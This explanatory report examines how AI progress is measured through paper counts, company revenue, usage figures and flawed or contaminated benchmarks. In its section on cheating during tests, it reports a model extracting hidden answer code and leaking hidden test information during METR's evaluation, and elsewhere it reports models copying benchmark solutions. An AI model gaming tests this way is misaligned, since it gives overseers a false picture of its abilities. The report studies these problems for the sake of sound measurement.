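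An effect of that size could still change the totals. If a fifth of authors each wrote a third more papers, the total would rise by about 7%, slightly more than the growth in AI papers in 2024. Faster writing could therefore produce that much growth with no increase in research. This is not an estimate of what happened, because adoption was spread over more than one year.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to go on to be published if they showed no signs of language model use, but less likely if they did. Polished writing is therefore no longer a good guide to quality. But language models also helped researchers who are not native English speakers, and some of the extra papers may report sound work that would otherwise have taken longer to appear.

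arXiv responded in October 2025 by restricting review articles and position papers in computer science, which summarise a field or argue for a view. It now accepts them only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Its moderators explained that language models had made such papers easy to produce and that hundreds of review articles were arriving every month. The change should lower the count of computer science preprints, for reasons that have nothing to do with the pace of research.

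Large conferences have also tightened their rules. CVPR, a computer vision conference, limited each author to 25 submissions in 2025, and for its 2026 meeting ICLR, a machine learning conference, required authors to disclose their use of language models. Submissions to NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Its acceptance rate rose from about 20% to 25%, so the number of accepted papers grew from about 1,900 to 5,290. When a conference accepts a roughly constant share of submissions, the number of accepted papers depends mostly on the number submitted.

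### Gains that did not add up

Even when each paper reports a better result, the field may not be improving. Suppose the best existing system scores 0.30 on a test, and ten papers each start with a weak system that scores 0.22 and raise it to 0.25. Each paper reports a gain of about 14%, but none of the ten systems is as good as the one that already existed. If the gains had built on one another, the score would have risen from 0.22 to 0.79.

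In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues found this pattern in text retrieval, the technology behind search engines. They collected results on standard test collections from papers at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of papers claimed improvements, often statistically significant ones, but the team found little evidence that results improved overall during the decade. The baselines that researchers tried to beat were often worse than the median system from the original evaluations, and only a handful of experiments beat the best original system.

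Recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, had a similar problem. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Properly tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

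Tuning also explained most of the apparent progress in metric learning, in which a system learns to place similar images close together. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods that were over a decade old. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim retrained old and new methods with the same network and the same procedure for choosing settings, without using the test data to choose them. The newer methods were then marginally better at best. Earlier papers had often given the new method a better network or selected its settings using the test data.

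These three studies cover specific fields at specific times, and all predate current language models, but the problem has continued. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested models under standardised conditions after a wave of papers claimed better mathematical reasoning. One popular test, from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, had only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raised the score by 3.3 percentage points. Scores also changed with the random seed (the number that determines a model's random choices), the wording of the prompt and the hardware.

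Under standardised conditions, reinforcement learning produced much smaller gains than the papers had claimed. Training on worked examples gave more consistent gains that carried over better to other tests. These results show that dozens of papers reporting gains can be weaker evidence than one careful comparison. The researchers mainly tested small, openly available models, so reinforcement learning may still have improved the leading companies' much larger models.

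A large number of papers may even make it harder for new ideas to spread. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a field grew, citations became more concentrated on papers that were already well known. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. New papers also became less likely to join the most-cited group. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who face too many papers rely on the ones everybody knows.

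AI researchers now publish well over 100,000 papers a year, so the same may be happening in AI. But the transformer, the design behind most current language models, became central within a few years of its publication in 2017, when AI was already a large field. A visible improvement in performance can apparently overcome the crowding. Citations also measure researchers' attention, which can stay on old papers while capability improves.

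### What counts are good for

Counts do show where researchers focus their effort. The number of papers on generative AI rose from about 13,000 in 2023 to 34,000 in 2024. That increase of about 21,000 is larger than the increase of about 15,000 in all AI papers, so researchers must have switched to the topic or started describing existing work in its terms. This information could help a government decide what expertise it needs or a student choose a subject.

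Paper counts are less useful for tracking progress in the most capable systems. Industry produces nearly all notable models but wrote only 11.5% of AI papers in 2024. The number it contributed to the 100 most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, and Stanford HAI links the decline to companies publishing less often and in less detail. The organisations that build the best systems could therefore make large advances while publishing few papers.

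*Measuring AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a way to make paper counts more informative. The method first groups related papers and identifies fast-growing research areas. Experts in each area then check whether benchmark results are also improving. CSET tried this on three topics: recognising the same person in different images, identifying speakers by voice, and generating images.

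Paper counts and benchmark scores are more useful together than either is alone. If the number of papers grows while the best scores stay flat, the extra work may not be producing better systems, or the benchmark may be saturated. If scores rise while the number of papers does not, the advances may be coming from companies that publish little. But the scores need to come from comparable tests. The decade of retrieval research that Armstrong and colleagues studied would have looked productive judged by the number of papers and the gains they claimed, even though the best score on each collection looked stagnant.

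## Investment, revenue and use

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish few papers, but they disclose a lot about their finances, especially when they sell shares to the public. Investment depends on what people expect AI to earn, revenue is what customers pay for it, and use is how often people and programs run it. The three can change independently, and none directly measures capability.

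The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does not plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026), so much of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks.

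### Investment and expectations

Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That is about eight times the $183 billion that Fortune (2026) gives for December 2025. Anthropic's quarterly revenue also grew about eightfold between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, so its valuation rose roughly in line with its revenue.

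Over shorter periods, Anthropic's valuation rose and fell without matching changes in Claude's ability. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and $1.2 to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on November 5. On the first day of trading, the valuation briefly passed $2 trillion again.

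Capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, also depends on expectations. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Auditors check these companies' past spending, but the 2026 figure is a plan. Some AI companies borrow to pay for their equipment, and *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) links investors' growing caution partly to higher borrowing costs. A rise in interest rates could therefore cut capital spending without any change in what AI can do.

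Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Some of these contracts are easy to leave. For example, Anthropic can cancel a deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Other contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the computers.

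### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The quarterly figures below combine the 2025 total with numbers from ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated by subtraction.

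| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | – |
| Q4 2025 | $2.05 billion | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 131% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

American rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited figures for part of a year, so the annual totals are more reliable than the 2026 quarterly figures. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. That is almost exactly the rate of the fourth quarter of 2025, so the two quarters in between look like the exception. If growth continued at 47% a quarter, revenue would still multiply by more than four and a half each year.

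Before the prospectus, outsiders had only run rates, which scale a recent period's revenue up to a year. Fortune reported a run rate of $47 billion for Anthropic in May 2026. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $46.2 billion, so the unaudited figure was about right.

OpenAI's revenue figures are harder to check. According to The Paypers, a source told Reuters in October that OpenAI had given investors an annualised figure of $50 billion and projected $70 billion for the end of 2026. Axios had already reported nearly $70 billion in September. The two reports may use different definitions, but the gap of about $20 billion exceeds Anthropic's revenue for any quarter so far.

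Accounting choices also affect comparisons between companies. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, that company keeps a fee and passes on the rest. A developer can report the full price as revenue and the fee as a cost (gross accounting) or report only what it receives (net accounting). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) argues that Anthropic's gross accounting inflates its revenue relative to companies that report net. Fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so subtracting them would cut that half's revenue from $16.3 billion to about $13.6 billion. Revenue would still have grown more than tenfold in a year.

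Profit is a worse guide to progress in capability than revenue. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, mostly because its convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares, rose in value as the company's valuation rose. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

### Customers, use and price

Revenue is the product of three quantities:

Revenue = customers × use per customer × price per unit of use

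Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers who each use 100 million tokens a month. (A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes.) At $10 per million tokens, each customer pays $1,000 and monthly revenue is $1 million. A year later, the developer has 2,000 customers, each uses 200 million tokens a month, and the price has fallen to $7.50. Each customer now pays $1,500 and monthly revenue is $3 million. Revenue could triple in this way without any change to the model.

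Anthropic's results allow a rough version of this breakdown. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12.3 times that of a year earlier. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent nine times as much as they had a year before (Inc. Russia, 2026). If the measure covers all customers, existing ones account for about 73% of third-quarter revenue and new ones for 27%.

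The number of customers who bring in at least $100,000 a year rose 12.5-fold, from about 950 to 11,900. This count includes both new customers and old ones who now spend more, such as a customer whose spending rises from $20,000 to $180,000. The increase therefore doesn't show that new customers drove nearly all the growth.

Use per customer may grow because Claude can now do more of the customer's work. It may also grow because employees gradually learn the tool, or because a newer model writes more tokens to do the same task. Anthropic calls its pricing "pay-for-intelligence", but most of its revenue depends on how much customers use the models, and customers pay as much for a wrong answer as for a right one of the same length.

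### What else moves revenue

Wider distribution can raise an AI company's sales even if its models don't improve. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that cloud companies' sales of Claude made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Cloud customers can buy Claude through their existing accounts instead of negotiating with a new supplier.

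Price cuts can raise or lower revenue. If a developer lowers its price by 20%, use must rise by 25% to keep revenue level. OpenAI has cut prices on its cheaper models and, according to The Paypers, said that use rose as a result. Anthropic estimated that price reductions and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. At the same level of use, growth without them would have been 52% instead of 47%. But use would probably have been lower, since companies offer discounts to increase it. The Information's *Anthropic Is Pushing New Products, and Big Discounts* describes the discounts as part of Anthropic's effort to expand beyond coding. The price of a fixed level of ability also tends to fall, so a customer may pay less each year for the same work.

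A shortage of computing power can limit revenue however good the model is, because a company cannot sell answers it lacks the chips to produce. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought extra capacity under short-term contracts, at significantly higher prices than in its multi-year deals. Nolan reports that these purchases were the main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Some of that quarter's revenue growth may therefore have come from using the extra chips to serve existing demand.

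The same money can also count as both investment and revenue, because suppliers often invest in the AI companies they sell to. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the cloud company's computers. Investment in AI and cloud revenue both rise by $10 billion, although no outside customer has bought anything. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $15 billion, while Anthropic has committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Even if Anthropic spent all of Amazon's money with Amazon, most of the $110 billion would have to come from elsewhere.

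Such deals inflate investment and cloud revenue more than they inflate Anthropic's own sales. But investors' money also reaches Anthropic through its customers. Inc. Russia reports that growth in token spending comes mainly from venture-backed companies. If investors stopped funding those companies, Anthropic's revenue could fall even if Claude remained just as capable.

A single company's revenue also depends on its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter largely to a period when its models compared poorly with others, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra can explain only part of the slowdown, because OpenAI did not begin releasing it until September. An executive at Jellyfish, which sells tools for software developers, told Inc. Russia that Astra had not slowed Anthropic, because large customers had built their work around Claude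 and found it costly to switch. On either account, Anthropic's revenue is a poor measure of Claude's absolute ability. It can fall while every model gets better, if rivals improve faster, and can hold up even when Claude falls behind, if switching is costly. Adding up revenue across the industry removes the effect of customers moving between companies, but not the effects of price, distribution or borrowed money.

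### Counting use

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI's announcements at its developer conferences. No outside auditor has verified these figures. They count someone who asked for one recipe the same as someone who worked with ChatGPT all day, so they show how widely the product is used but very little about how much work it does.

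Use can also grow far faster than revenue. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. This use brings in no revenue. Much of it comes from agents that run experiments, process data and write code, and a single employee can start many of them at once. Anthropic believes these agents speed up its research, but a 250-fold rise in use does not mean that research increased as much.

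The main source on AI adoption across American businesses is a regular survey by the US Census Bureau. The Bureau originally asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, but now asks about use in any business function. A furniture maker that uses AI only to write advertisements would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. If 9% of firms used AI in production and another 8% used it only for other work, the new question would raise measured adoption from 9% to 17% without any firm changing what it did.

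A chart that joins the two series will therefore show a surge caused partly by the change in the question's wording. When the same question is compared over time, adoption rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Adoption grew steadily but much more slowly than Anthropic's revenue, which suggests that existing users' spending contributes more to revenue growth than new firms do.

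### The case for money

Despite these problems, revenue has some advantages over test scores. It has a true zero, so $20 billion is exactly twice $10 billion. Zero revenue means no sales, while a score of zero on a benchmark may mean only that the questions were too hard.

Revenue is also hard to fake for long. Auditors check it, and customers who get nothing useful can stop paying. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, so their continued spending is decent evidence that they find Claude useful. They also try it on their own work, which covers far more kinds of task than any benchmark. Customers who break Anthropic's rules provide some evidence too. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that these customers brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, and that they probably include rival developers who train their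 own models on Claude's answers.

Revenue does not weight all customers' judgments equally, though. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a decision by one of them could affect revenue more than the decisions of thousands of small firms. Revenue also has a true zero, but this does not give capability one, so Claude need not be twice as capable when customers spend twice as much on it.

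Gregory Lewis made a more modest case in August 2026, arguing that economic measures are the least bad ones available because they avoid having to define capability. What a customer will pay for an upgrade shows how much it is worth to them, even if nobody can say how much more capable the new model is. Economic figures also matter in their own right. People know why they should care if unemployment doubles, but it is unclear how much an ECI of 300 would matter. Lewis accepted that subsidies and circular financing can distort the figures, and that effects on employment remain hard to find while revenue rises sharply. His argument supports using economic measures to judge how much AI matters to the economy, but they are less useful for judging whether a model can do a dangerous task that few people would pay for.

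AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses revenue as one anchor for its forecasts. The basic method is to choose a level of revenue that would imply AI was doing a large share of the world's work, then extend current growth until revenue reaches that level. If the level is $10 trillion a year, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, equivalent to $68 billion a year, would have to grow about 147-fold. That would take two years at the past year's growth rate, a little over three at the third quarter's rate, and just over seven if revenue doubled each year. The resulting date depends heavily on which quarters' growth one extends and on the choice of $10 trillion.

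If revenue reflects usefulness, that usefulness should eventually show up in customers' own results. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of large firms were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. On its face, this counts against the argument that firms pay for AI because it helps them.

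The survey result is not decisive. The question has a threshold, so a firm whose gain rose from 1% of profit to 5% would count the same in both years. New projects also cost money before they pay off, and competition may force firms to pass savings on to customers. But all of this could also be true if many firms were buying agents because their competitors were.

The sums are also small for the buyers. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, yet Inc. Russia reports that most Fortune 500 companies see no marked effect from AI so far. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $100,000 is 0.001% of sales. Managers can approve that much for an experiment whose success or failure would not noticeably change the company's profits.

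## When a benchmark score misstates ability

Benchmarks measure performance more directly than revenue does, because they record whether a system completed a task. But a score also depends on the quality of the questions and marking, the software around the model, and the developer's choice of which results to publish, so it can overstate or understate what the system can do.

### Faulty tests and contamination

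SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from open-source projects. A model reads a bug report or request and changes the project's code, and hidden tests then determine whether the change works. The project's own programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the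 description.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that models often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. A perfect programmer with no inside knowledge might therefore score only about 84%. The audit also skipped the problems that o3 usually passed, where one would expect to find tests that accept wrong answers.

Contamination can raise a model's score when its training data includes test questions or answers. SWE-bench is exposed to this because its problems and solutions are public. To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of the original fixes or descriptions for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID. The models had clearly been trained on some of the benchmark, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points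 this added to their scores.

Contamination can also help a model pass a faulty test. If a test requires a name that the problem description doesn't mention, a good programmer who has never seen the fix will fail, but a model that has memorized it will pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a detail that was in the project's release notes but not in the description. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memorization may not have caused that rise, but such a small gain near the top of this benchmark is poor evidence of better programming.

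In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests rejected correct work, while others checked so little that incomplete work could pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, the fault engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little.

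The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, although only 66% to 73% of the tasks appear to be sound, so it must have passed some broken ones. By the engineers' count, broken tasks contributed at least 14 points to its score. Lax tests probably account for some of those points, and copying may account for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

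Even so, broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise in the best score, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the worst case, where the earlier model passed only sound tasks and the later one passed every broken task, the success rate on sound tasks would still have doubled, from 35% to 70%. This calculation assumes that the engineers found all the broken tasks, and the models may still have copied answers to the sound ones.

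Errors in an answer key usually lower scores, because correct answers are marked wrong. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems in several tiers, with Tier 4 the hardest. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

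The correction makes earlier and later scores hard to compare. GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 31% on the original Tier 4 in January, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that by June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on the corrected version. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were impossible to get right, GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved 31 of every 58 valid problems, or 53%, and the correction would account for about 22 of the 57 points between the two scores. The real effect could be smaller, because the 42% covers all tiers and some of the errors may have been minor.

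### The harness around the model

A harness is the software, tools and instructions wrapped around a model during a test. A different harness can change a score greatly even when the model and the questions stay the same. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains the difference between the two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize tested the model with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model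 reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A weak harness can make a model score far below its ability. Astra scored higher at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run ($18,817 compared with $26,098).

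The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies because the harness gives them the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do with the features OpenAI designed for it.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a gain of 55 points, but the mismatched comparison made it look like 92.

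A more elaborate harness doesn't always help. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* mentions an experiment on another set of open mathematics problems in which neither a more elaborate agent nor a library of research papers improved accuracy. Extra memory may matter more in a long game, where the model has to learn the rules as it plays, than in a problem that states everything at the start.

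### Cheating during a test

A model can also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it. While measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its submission included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

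METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

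All three methods have flaws. Counting cheating as failure understates ability if the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for a trick instead of the required work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, although 11.3 hours follows its standard method. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

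METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this partly on other test results from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one doubtful result, but the result can't then serve as independent evidence for the trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

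### Selective reporting

Accurate scores can mislead if a developer publishes only the best ones. Suppose a developer tests ten equally capable versions of a model, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest score will be about 4.6 points above the versions' true level. If the developer publishes only that score, the model will appear to have improved even though no version is better than the others.

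A developer can also choose which test conditions to emphasise. OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the opening lines of its launch announcement, although ARC Prize treats the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, as the fair basis for comparing companies.

Selective reporting is a particular problem with announcements that AI has solved an open mathematics problem. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, observed that "successes are announced and failures are not." Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of attempts at problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which 1% to 2% succeeded, mostly on easier problems. At 1.5%, 1,000 attempts would produce about 15 solutions and 2,000 about 30, so the number of announcements could double just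 because people tried twice as often.

Solving a problem also shows a new ability only if earlier models could not have solved it. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that a mathematician later got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. The older model may already have had much of the necessary ability. But reproducing a known result is easier than finding it, especially with an expert choosing the prompts.

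OpenAI announced ten more mathematical results from Astra in August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, an Anthropic mathematician said that Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours without internet access. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so this claim needs independent confirmation. If it is right, counting only announced results would exaggerate Astra's lead over other models.

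### Saturation and harder replacements

Steady improvement looks like a slowdown when scores on a test are already close to the maximum. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this by giving each question a difficulty. A question separates the best systems most clearly when its difficulty is close to their ability. If it is much easier, they all answer it correctly, and if it is much harder, they all fail.

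In the simplified example below, ability rises by one unit every year. The chance of answering a question correctly follows a standard S-shaped curve. The new test's questions are four units harder than the old test's.

| Year | Old test | Gain on old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | – | 0.2% |
| 1 | 27% | 15 points | 0.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 23 points | 2% |
| 3 | 73% | 23 points | 5% |
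| 4 | 88% | 15 points | 12% |
| 5 | 95% | 7 points | 27% |
| 6 | 98% | 3 points | 50% |

Ability rose by the same amount every year, but someone who saw only the old test would think that progress had nearly stopped by year 6. On the new test, the same improvement looks like an acceleration.

Faulty questions can make benchmark scores level off sooner. If SWE-bench Verified has a ceiling near 84%, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% closed about two-thirds of the remaining gap. The ceiling is not absolute, since GPT-5.2 passed some of the problems thought to be impossible, but it makes the six-point rise look less like stagnation.

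Researchers usually replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, switched its public dashboard from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro as scores approached the ceiling. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that the old set used only Python, while the new one includes four programming languages. The best scores on Pro started at 23.3%, far below those on Verified, so a chart that joined the two would appear to show a collapse in programming ability. In the example above, switching tests after year 4 would make the score fall from 88% to 27% in a year of normal progress. Statistical methods can link two versions, but only if enough of the same models have taken both.

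*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Even the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated within a few months. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98%, which leaves about one of the benchmark's 43 problems unsolved.

### New, private and unsolved problems

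Despite these faults, several results suggest that rising scores do not mostly reflect better preparation for tests. If they did, the gains should largely disappear on problems that developers could not have prepared for.

FrontierMath's problems are unpublished. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the same corrected version of Tier 4, so the correction can't explain the difference. OpenAI supports FrontierMath financially, so its models' scores might deserve less weight, but that concern doesn't apply to Anthropic's Fable 5.

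First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems whose solutions researchers have found but not published, so published solutions could not have supplied the answers. In October 2026, thirty experts graded anonymised solutions to ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven and that ProofCouncil, an academic harness built on Astra, solved nine. Each total was two higher than in the previous batch, but with only ten problems that gain could easily be chance, and the new batch may have been easier.

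Preparation may still explain some differences between models. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose parameters are public, solved none of the ten problems. First Proof contrasts this with Epoch AI's earlier finding that such open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly four months on general benchmarks. Open-weight models may owe more of their benchmark scores to preparation than closed models do, or they may be particularly weak at research mathematics.

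Problems that nobody has solved provide an even stricter test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved ones for their interest and difficulty. He had criticised using the full catalogue as a benchmark because it includes obscure problems that turned out to be easy. For this set, he chose only problems whose solution, if found by a human, would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

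A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A checking program compares the submitted statement with the original and rejects any extra assumptions, which makes cheating much harder. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and has no internet access or human help.

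A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. It disproved one by finding a counterexample, at a cost of $218, and proved the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The budgets were unequal because OpenAI had not published Astra's prices. Epoch AI used Sol's, which were about half as high, so Astra could spend nearly twice the intended amount. Epoch AI later recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution that had cost $405. However, Astra was shown the wrong remaining budget during the run, and the right figure might have changed how it spent the money.

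Astra's lead of two solved problems to zero could be luck. If Astra and another model were equally capable, and each solution was equally likely to come from either, Astra would get both about a quarter of the time. Luck is less likely given that Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four. The other models had only one attempt at each problem, so they might also succeed sometimes.

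Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets outside the official test. Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, but the total cost rose from about $20,000 to over $220,000. Reporting only that it solved five problems, without the number of attempts and the cost, would have made the 3% score look like 7%.

By October 29, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, counting solutions from any source, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. These solutions did not come from attempts under Epoch AI's fixed conditions, so the 17 are not comparable with Astra's two. They may also enter the training data of future models, so Epoch AI suggests comparing those models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended. Excluding the 17 would leave 51 problems and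 remove the two that currently separate Astra from the other models.

The 3% score may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked an earlier result the argument relied on.

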